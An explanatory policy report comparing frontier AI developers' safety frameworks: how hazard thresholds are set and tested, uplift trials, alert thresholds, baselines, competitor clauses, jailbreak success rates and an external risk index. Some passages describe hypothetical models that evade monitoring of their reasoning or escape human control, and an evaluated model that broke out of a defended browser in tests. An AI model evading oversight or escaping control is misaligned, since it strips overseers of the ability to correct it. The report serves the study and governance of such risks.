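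OpenAI's reason is that it believes many of these risks, including influence operations, are best handled by monitoring a model after release rather than by testing it beforehand. This is a reasonable argument about where to find evidence. The success of an influence campaign depends on how many accounts its organisers control, whom they can reach and whether anyone notices them, and testing an unreleased model reveals little of this. After release, OpenAI can look for coordinated abuse among its users and close the accounts involved.

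Monitoring can't replace a threshold, because it can't delay a release or cover open-weight models. OpenAI could train a model far more persuasive than any before it without crossing a persuasion threshold, because neither of its published frameworks contains one.

Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe possible harms, such as threats to human existence, and does not follow any statutory definition. A separate document covers figures set by law, such as those in SB 53.

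Anthropic's voluntary policy mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. Once the threshold for misaligned AI is met, Anthropic recommends that any developer show that its models will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Developers could do this partly with evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Such evidence covers a model's own tendencies but not people who deliberately use a persuasive model against others.

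The Frontier Compliance Framework is broader. Anthropic's announcement of it in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the description in Anthropic's Transparency Hub also included harmful manipulation. Anthropic does not explain the difference, and the announcement may have been incomplete. But the sequence is what one would expect if the company started from California's list and then had to account for Europe's. Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating model capabilities "against these risk categories", which should mean that manipulation has tiers too.

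Anthropic (2026) also proposed a shorter list for US law in June. Its first three categories are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. The fourth is AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The list omits manipulation and does not name chemical weapons. An earlier federal proposal, which Anthropic summarised in December 2025, covered all four CBRN hazards. Anthropic's own policy still treats chemical and biological weapons together, so the narrower proposal does not show that the company has stopped worrying about chemistry. But a law with that list would no longer oblige other developers to cover chemical weapons.

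### Whether a legal list produces a threshold

OpenAI's entry on manipulation doesn't define a capability threshold, explain how to test whether a model has reached it, or say what would happen if one did. The entry is the best evidence that legal lists produce only formal coverage, in which a company includes the required heading without setting a threshold. It also appears to fall short of Measure 4.1, which calls for measurable tiers. However, the published document only summarizes the safety framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI may have given the regulator more detail than it has made public.

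Nuclear weapons are a second example from the same document. The Code names all four CBRN hazards, and OpenAI titles its category "CBRN". But the tier for models that help novices mentions only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its argument about classified information. OpenAI has moved nuclear capability from a research list to a legal category without saying what a model would have to do to cross a nuclear threshold.

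Even where OpenAI has real tiers, the law does not seem to have changed where they begin. The second and third CBRN tiers have the same definitions as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, although the newer document's threshold for harm is dozens of times lower in deaths and more than a hundred times lower in money. A model that could help someone kill 60 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching the second tier. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a novice who can make a chemical weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000. But tiers derived from the legal definition would probably differ from those in the Preparedness Framework.

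OpenAI's legal document also contains evidence for the other side, starting with its treatment of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework puts the ability to undermine safeguards on its research list and sets no threshold for it. The newer legal document describes a second tier, at which a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and a third, at which monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. Even so, an outsider can now compare a test result with a published description. Because loss of control is on the legal list, OpenAI has done for it much of what Mowshowitz asked for in 2025, which was to write down the levels before the tests were ready.

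Google shows that a developer can attach consequences to a manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind introduced the manipulation CCL in version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code. If a model comes close enough to that level to trigger an alert, Google assesses how near it is and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the level, Google can release it outside the company only after concluding, with a safety case as support, that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In April 2026, Google added one lower threshold for CBRN and another for misalignment and machine-learning research, but none for manipulation. It says it may add more as its threat models develop.

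The timing suggests that the Code influenced Google, but does not prove it. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed the same chapter, and METR found no manipulation threshold in their main policies that December. Any of them may have a compliance document that METR did not compare. Still, if the Code alone were enough to produce a threshold, one would probably appear in more than one company's main policy. Google probably also had its own reasons for thinking it could define and test a dangerous level of manipulation.

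Another argument for the law is that it makes promises harder to drop. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's own policy included nuclear and radiological weapons. The thresholds in version 3.4 do not, but Anthropic still assesses both under its compliance framework. Without the law, that coverage might have disappeared. A developer can revise a compliance framework too. OpenAI says it will publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days, which would make a retreat visible. But developers have to do only what their frameworks say, and OpenAI could keep every promise in its manipulation entry without testing for manipulation.

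Developers' thresholds match what they can measure more closely than what the law lists. California and the EU both list chemical weapons, and developers have working thresholds for them, but most had those thresholds before either set of rules applied. Both also list nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI has no good test and no specific threshold. Only the EU lists manipulation, and developers' treatment of it ranges from a full CCL at Google to a paragraph at OpenAI. Listing a hazard seems able to make a signatory write about it, and for loss of control it led OpenAI to publish tiers it had not published before. But it has not yet made OpenAI define a level for a hazard that the company doubts it can usefully test before release. The AI Office could find out whether the law can do this by asking OpenAI for the manipulation tiers that Measure 4.1 requires.

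## How a threshold is derived from a threat scenario and tested

A code can require a developer to write a measurable tier for a hazard, but the developer's staff still have to decide where the tier begins. They start with a threat scenario and end with a test score. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, sets out most of the steps in between, which lead to the "minimal set of capabilities" that defines each Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google does not publish the scenarios behind its levels, so the worked examples below use invented numbers.

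### From a scenario to a written threshold

A scenario has an attacker, a result and a route to that result. The result must be specific, and the Frontier Model Forum gives two examples: people with low or moderate skill making known chemical weapons, and experts making new biological ones. Analysts then list the attacker's tasks, the model abilities that would help, and the other tools the attacker would need. The choice of attacker affects the rest of the analysis because a novice lacks things an expert already has, so the same model may help the novice a great deal and the expert hardly at all.

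Next, the analysts look for the steps most likely to stop the attacker. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of planning it properly, a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, a 5% chance of completing the technical work and a 40% chance of carrying out the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.009, or 0.9%. A model that makes the planning perfect raises this to 1%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. A model that raises the technical step from 5% to 20% raises it to 3.6%, a gain of 2.7 points. The technical help increases the chance of a successful attack by 27 times as much as the planning advice, although the planning advice might look more alarming to someone reading the conversation.

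The same calculation shows the limit of a model's help. Even if the technical work always succeeded, the novice would still fail more than four times in five, because the model can't supply materials or carry out the attack. The steps are rarely independent, since a person who manages one hard step is probably better at the others too. Someone who fails can also often try again. A chain like this is therefore more useful for finding which step matters most than for predicting how often attacks succeed.

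The analysts can now state the smallest set of abilities that would remove the limit. For this novice, the set might be diagnosing a failed procedure from a vague description and adapting the advice to poor equipment. It would exclude reciting textbook facts, which the novice can already look up. If the analysts include an ability that attackers don't need, a model that lacks it will pass and may still help them. This error matters because Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as safe enough to release, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. If the analysts leave out an ability that attackers do need, harmless models will trigger the whole process.

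One hazard may need several such sets, because there may be several routes to the harm. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

The developer then writes the threshold. A model reaches Google's CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds expected harm "at severe scale". The wording covers the attacker, the scenario, the effect and the size of the harm, but it doesn't mention any abilities. If Google has written down the minimal set of abilities, it must be in internal documents. Google's threshold for automated AI research is more concrete. A model reaches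 it if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google can watch its own research teams at work, which it can't do with attackers.

The scenario also determines part of the response. For the CBRN level, Google recommends security that can protect the model's weights from insiders and from well-resourced groups without state backing. This is weaker than the protection it recommends for automated AI research, because it reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts.

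### Severity per attack and expected harm

Google gives no figure for "severe scale", and the phrase "expected harm" leaves open whether many small attacks could add up to it. The answer makes a large difference. With safeguards set aside and harm counted in deaths, the rough formula for added harm becomes:

added expected deaths per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here L is the number of deaths per successful attempt, N is still the number of attempts per year, and p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. Two hypothetical hazards give the same result.

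| | Rare attack | Frequent attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year (N) | 2 | 200 |
| Uplift (p₁ − p₀) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per success (L) | 10,000 | 20 |
| Added successes a year | 0.02 | 10 |
| Added expected deaths a year | 200 | 200 |

Only the rare attack passes a test based on the severity of each event. California's law, for example, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so the frequent attack would fall outside it unless it also injured many people. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries and doesn't say they must happen in one event. But it also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which suggests that the definition is meant for single events.

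It makes sense to treat the two hazards differently because people can learn from experience only with the frequent attack. It would produce ten extra successes a year, so the police and the developer would notice within months and could respond. The rare attack would produce one extra success every 50 years on average, and that success would kill 10,000 people, so the safeguards have to be in place before it happens.

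On the other hand, the frequent attack kills just as many people, and its estimate would soon be based on real cases. A developer that considers only severity per event leaves those 200 deaths to its ordinary usage policies, which can't delay a release. Google's Tracked Capability Level for CBRN narrows this gap, but Google gives no figure for "significant" harm either, so an outsider can't tell whether 20 deaths would qualify.

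A developer could avoid the problem by setting a limit on expected deaths, but it would have to guess most of the inputs. If each of the three factors could be off threefold, the result could be off 27-fold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) still want developers to attempt something similar. They scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and they criticize thresholds for often using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

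They would have each company state a maximum probability and severity of harm. It would then pair each measure of risk with a measure of how well its safeguards must work at that level of risk. An explicit limit would also make it obvious when a company weakened its standards. Because the risk estimate could be off by a factor of 27, such a limit could not settle many decisions by itself. But a company that published its guesses for N and L would at least show outsiders which of the two its decision depended on.

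### Tests that stand in for the threshold

Developers then choose tests that stand in for the threshold. Google bases its "early warning evaluations" on the scenarios behind each level, and tries to give the model the extra software and computing power that an attacker would probably give it.

An automated test supports a conclusion about attacks only if three assumptions hold. A high score has to mean that the model has the ability being tested, that ability has to help a real person at the step that limits them, and that help has to change whether the whole project succeeds. A randomised trial with human subjects can check the second assumption and part of the third.

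*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use large language models or a comparison group that relied on the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

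The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole workflow. In the group with language models 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). These rates are consistent with 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A simple calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6 percentage points for the uplift.

The other results were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 included both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

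Models of that generation already did well on written biology tests, but the trial shows that this did not lead to a large gain in laboratory work. A smaller gain is still possible, because the interval includes uplifts of 1 and 5 points, the values for the two invented hazards. A trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 7%, and nearly 500 in each for a rise from 6% to 11%. Trials of a practical size can therefore rule out very large effects but not the small ones that would matter for a rare attack with thousands of victims.

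The trial also tested mid-2025 models, and a null result for those models can't be assumed to hold for more capable ones. A developer would need to repeat the trial for each generation, and might release another model before the trial was finished. This is why developers still rely mostly on automated tests, which are faster, in chemistry as well as biology.

### The alert threshold

Developers test models only periodically, so they need a warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). An alert should go off if a model might reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

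The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve and how often staff test them. Suppose staff believe that a score of 80 on a troubleshooting test corresponds to the CCL, that new models have been gaining 3 points a month, and that the next full assessment is four months away. A model could gain 12 points before that assessment, so the alert can be no higher than 68. If repeated runs of the test differ by up to 5 points, a cautious team would set it at 63. If models were gaining 5 points a month instead, the team would set it at 55. Google says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress makes the gap too small.

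This arithmetic assumes steady progress. Stelling and colleagues argue for safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, but a margin based on last year's trend gives little protection against a sudden jump. The interval between full assessments can also vary. Google does one before first releasing a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting its risk. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

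After an alert, Google's staff write a response plan that usually consists mainly of safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a company change the threshold after a model has triggered the alert. Outsiders can judge the change only if the company publishes the old value, the new one and the reason.

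The last step is deciding whether to release the model, and test results are only part of the evidence. When Google judges the residual risk of a model that has reached a CCL for misuse, it may consider how widely it plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Past misuse is evidence about N in the formula, so the number of attempts can affect the decision. Google doesn't identify who decides beyond "the appropriate governance function".

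### Fixed and moving baselines

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so a developer can change the result by choosing a different baseline. Some baselines include only the tools available at a fixed date, while others are updated to include the tools people have now. The table's entries for Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey, and those companies may have changed their rules since then.

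| Developer | What it compares the model with | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry | Fixed |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Largely fixed |
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, for its first assessment of capability | Fixed |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Moving |
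| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | Moving |

A moving baseline allows the "risk creep" that the Forum warns about, in which risk rises gradually without any model crossing the threshold. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI, each new model adds 2 percentage points, and a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 5 points. Against a fixed baseline, the third model crosses the threshold because the success rate has risen by 6 points. If the developer instead compares each model with the one before, the uplift is 2 points each time and no model crosses. After six models, attackers succeed 13% of the time. With two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, each release adds 400 expected deaths a year, and the six together add 2,400.

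The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a release changes. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve, because once every new model is far above it, crossing the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another.

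Fixed baselines are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. A comparison group without generative AI needs a search engine that doesn't return AI-written answers and participants who haven't learned the subject from a chatbot. These conditions become more artificial each year. A developer can still estimate what people could have done in 2021, but the estimate will rely more on expert opinion and less on direct comparison.

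Several companies use both types. They measure a model's capability against a fixed baseline, then consider other companies' models when deciding which safeguards it needs. The fixed baseline keeps capability results comparable from year to year, but risk creep can still occur when companies decide how much protection is enough.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's marginal risk clause lets it relax safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise overall risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI includes the baseline risk from other companies' models in the evidence the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether safeguards are sufficient for any release. It does not repeat the announcement requirement there, so a competitor's conduct could affect an ordinary release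 decision without the public knowing.

Google has a similar provision in its rules for releasing a model that has reached a misuse level. If another company's public model is at the same level and has less effective safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release is less likely to increase risk materially. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights if similar models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks. Google does not attach OpenAI's list of conditions to either provision.

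As the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor's model had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than that competitor and to press for regulation.

If two companies both keep the promise to stay more protective, they can't take turns undercutting each other, because neither may fall below the other. But both could still weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly better than those of a third company that has made no such promise. For example, if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests at one company, 95% at another and 40% at a third, the promise alone would let the first two drop to 41%. OpenAI's requirement not to increase overall risk would probably rule out a fall that large, but that requirement depends on the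 company's own estimate of overall risk.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies that measure risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. But a company that keeps expensive safeguards while others drop theirs may lose users to less protected models, and its caution may then do little to reduce the total risk. The clauses are easiest to defend when a company publishes the comparison, because outsiders can then check whether the other model is as capable and as poorly protected as the company believes.

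### Acting when nobody can rule a threshold out

A low score on a test for a necessary ability is good evidence that a model can't help carry out the threat scenario, if the testers tried hard enough to elicit that ability. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because it shows only that one obstacle is gone. As scores rise, a developer therefore often loses its reason for thinking a model is safe before it has proof that the model is dangerous. It can then wait for proof or act because it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold.

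Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 5 points and a study estimates 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. A developer that waits for proof that the model has crossed the threshold would release it without further safeguards, while a developer that acts on doubt would add them because the uplift could exceed 5 points. If a larger study narrowed the interval to between 2 and 4 points, both would release the model without further safeguards.

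When a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense for a developer to act without being sure that the model has crossed the threshold. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

Google builds this standard into its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if its abilities mean that Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a somewhat stricter trigger. The company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. In August 2026, OpenAI acted on the weaker condition.

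When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the monitoring used computing power and that many research workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, largely in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

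The 7 August announcement gave no probability. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold or one with a 95% chance, so the public could not tell how strong the evidence was. OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks trying to find out.

One test OpenAI used, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that level, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained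 full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI's 1 September finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was much firmer than the first, but it still involved judgment. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples involve browser software and one operating system. Unless OpenAI had unpublished evidence, it inferred from a few difficult targets that Astra could succeed against many others.

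OpenAI released the model two days later and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

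Later tests supported the early decision, so the precautions were not wasted, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the same rule would lead to a false alarm. False alarms are most likely where tests are weakest, because a developer with poor tests can rule out very little. If it applied the rule to every hazard it couldn't rule out, its findings would reflect the quality of its tests more than the abilities of its models. OpenAI limited this problem with Astra by treating its first conclusion as provisional and building a harder test.

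## How evaluators report capability and safety as separate results

A model may get a low score on a dangerous task because it can't do the task or because it refuses to try. Suppose a developer asks two models the same 100 questions about hazardous laboratory work. Model X refuses 60, answers 40 and gets 30 right. Model Y answers all 100 and also gets 30 right. Both score 30%, but X was right three times out of four when it answered. If X's refusals had nothing to do with how hard the questions were, its score breaks down like this:

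observed score = accuracy × (1 − refusal rate) = 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30

Anyone who bypassed X's refusals would have a model that answers 75% of such questions correctly. Y has no refusals to bypass, but most of the answers an attacker got from it would be wrong. A developer that published only the two scores would hide this difference. If it published only the refusal rates, Y would look more dangerous even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

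McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that a low score can also result from testers doing too little to draw out the ability. They also warn about developers that publish results only from models with safeguards in place. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards.

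### Two tests on two versions of the model

Developers usually measure capability on a variant of the model that rarely refuses, as in OpenAI's procedure, and test safeguards on the version that customers will use. For the safeguard test, staff act as attackers and try to make that version do what it should refuse.

Industry guidance makes the same division. The Frontier Model Forum has one report on capability assessments, which developers use to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety. Another covers how developers build and assess safeguards, which the Forum calls "mitigations".

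Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of its tests on AI models, covers only safeguards. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 was 6.2%, and the chemical figure was similar. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have just over a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts and a 96% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and a developer may close their accounts. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the model could help once its safeguards had failed, which is what the capability test is for.

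Safeguard results go out of date sooner than capability results, because a new jailbreak can invalidate them without changing the model's underlying abilities. If evaluators report the two separately, the developer can repeat the safeguard test and keep the capability finding.

A jailbreak test also covers only some of the risks safeguards address. According to *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, company frameworks prepare for misuse through the developer's own service, misaligned models and theft of model weights. Attacks on the released model are evidence about misuse through the service, but they don't show whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the service's filters.

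### From OpenAI's two grades to its two reports

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded a model's risk before and after safeguards on the same scale. Only the second grade decided whether OpenAI could release the model, and it had to be medium or lower. OpenAI could therefore release a model graded high before safeguards and medium after them under the same rule as a model graded medium both times, although only the first needed its safeguards to keep its risk at medium.

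The shared scale also made the second grade hard to measure, because staff had to decide what it meant for refusals and filters to lower a model from high to medium. The simplest method would be to repeat the capability test with the safeguards on, but a low score could again come from refusals that a determined attacker would get past.

The 2025 framework replaced the second grade with the Safeguards Report, so better safeguards can now justify a release without changing the finding in the Capabilities Report. But OpenAI also gave up the 2023 text's simple rule, which let outsiders at least check that the published grade was low enough, because the 2025 text has no grade.

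OpenAI followed the newer approach when it released Astra in September 2026 and let the Critical finding stand. If Astra had also been critical on the 2023 scale, OpenAI could have released it only after claiming that safeguards had lowered its risk two levels, to medium. Outsiders can more easily examine the claims OpenAI made instead, because one set covers what Astra can do and the other covers who can use it and how the company monitors them.

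A company that evaluates capability and safeguards separately may still publish more about one than the other. OpenAI's 2025 promise, which McCaslin and colleagues quote, covers the scope of testing, capability evaluations for each Tracked Category and the reasoning behind the decision to release, but does not separately mention the results of safeguard tests. A system card, the report that accompanies a release, could therefore give detailed capability scores and only describe the protections. This matters more as models cross thresholds, because the company can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. It must then rely on the safeguards to make its case, which is presumably why the forum post calls them "load bearing".

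### Concordia AI's four measures

Outside organisations can compare models from many developers, which no company's own report does. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that helped write the Shanghai framework, does this through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off tests by outsiders do not track change over time.

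In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score from tests of what it can do and a Safety Score from tests of how well it refuses, resists jailbreaks or behaves honestly. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is higher for models with more capability and less safety. Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score.

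Three invented models show how the frontier works. The index in the last column is capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100, a formula made up for this example.

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? | Example index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 90 | Yes | 8 |
| B | 70 | 40 | Yes | 42 |
| C | 60 | 60 | No | 24 |

C is not on the frontier because B is both more capable and less safe. B is on it because only A is more capable, and A is safer. A is on it because no model is more capable, even though A has the best safety score of the three and the lowest index. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is high-risk. C is off the frontier but has three times A's index.

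At the other end, a fourth model with a capability score of 5 and a safety score of 30 would also join the frontier because no other model has a lower safety score, even though it could give users very little help with anything.

The frontier is more useful as a shortlist for the riskiest model. Under any index that rises with capability and falls with safety, the model with the highest index must be on the frontier, because any model off it has a lower index than some other model that is more capable and less safe. An analyst can therefore draw up the shortlist without first deciding how much each score should count.

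The ranking within the shortlist does depend on how the analyst combines capability and safety. Under the multiplying rule, B is the riskiest model and A the least risky. A weighted average, with 90% of the weight on capability and 10% on lack of safety, would make A the riskiest, with a score of 73 against 69 for B and 58 for C. An analyst who expects attackers to get past most safeguards might prefer that weighting.

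*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes another research group's index, which multiplies scores for a model's misaligned motives, its capability to do harm and its ability to evade monitoring. It argues that loss of control requires all three, so a model with almost none of one factor should get a low score however high the others are. Multiplication is harder to justify when one factor is a safety score. A model that refused every request in the tests would get an index of zero, even though it might comply with an attack that nobody thought to test.

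### What the platform has found

The 2025 report used both capability and safety benchmarks. Its chemistry tests followed the same pattern as the biology tests in this table.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability: knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Capability: exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
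| CyBench | Capability: hacking contests | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability: finding errors in laboratory protocols | Four models did better than human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | Capability: planning cloning experiments | Two models did better than human experts |
| SciKnowEval | Safety: refusing harmful biological requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
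| SOSBench-Bio | Safety: refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Safety: resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Safety: honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia AI reported that the "cumulative maximum" of the Risk Index had risen over the year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. The cumulative maximum is the highest index that any model has reached so far, so it cannot fall. If the riskiest new model had an index of 40 in one quarter, 52 in the next and 30 in the third, the cumulative maximum would stay at 52 even though the newest models were safer. It is a reasonable measure of the riskiest model available, especially if people can still download that model, but it doesn't describe the typical one.

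Results varied by model family. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four domains. In cyber offence, biology and chemistry, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology.

The report also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, with models that answer directly. Reasoning models had much higher capability scores but about the same safety scores, and they made up most of the frontier. This is consistent with developers' work on reasoning improving capability without changing safeguards. But the two groups may also differ in age, size and developer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning itself.

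Running the same model in both modes avoids that problem. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes such a comparison for general ability. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 76.7 on a set of contest mathematics problems with its step-by-step mode on and 33.3 with it off. Safety scores for both modes would show whether turning it on also made the model better at refusing.

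The 2025 finding may no longer hold for misuse safeguards. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its announcement of the platform's first-quarter report with the claim that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and its 12 August headline was that risk indices had risen "severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

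A severalfold rise is far more than the 17% to 50% in the 2025 report, and it could have several causes. Models may have become much more capable. Their safeguards may have got worse, which strongly affects a multiplicative index when safety scores are high. Under the rule in the example above, a fall in safety from 95 to 80 would quadruple a model's index with no change in capability. The new version of the platform may also have changed the tests or the formula. Separating these causes requires scoring old and new models by the same method, so joining the 2025 and August 2026 figures into one trend would be a mistake.

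### Where the scores can mislead

Refusals can distort the index by lowering the capability score. Suppose a model would score 80 on a capability test with its refusals reduced, and the released version refuses half of all hazardous requests, for a safety score of 50. The multiplying rule gives an index of 40. If the testers have only the released version, and it also refuses half of the capability questions, its capability score drops to 40 and its index to 20. The same refusals then reduce the index twice. Questions that look like ordinary laboratory work may draw few refusals, so the size of the error will vary by benchmark.

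A developer can avoid this by using a variant that rarely refuses, but an outside group usually can't get one for a closed model. METR's template for the EU Code would give some outside evaluators access to such variants. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in current rules that include the lack of legal powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

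An average refusal rate can hide a weakness in one category. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests in three categories and 26% in a fourth has the same 80% average as a model that refuses 80% in every category, but an attacker who needs help in the fourth category will usually get it only from the first model. Refusal rates can also depend heavily on the choice of questions, as the two biological tests in Concordia AI's report show. On SciKnowEval, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, but on SOSBench-Bio, 35% refused fewer than a fifth. Averaging a model's scores on the two tests would hide most of a bad result on SOSBench-Bio.

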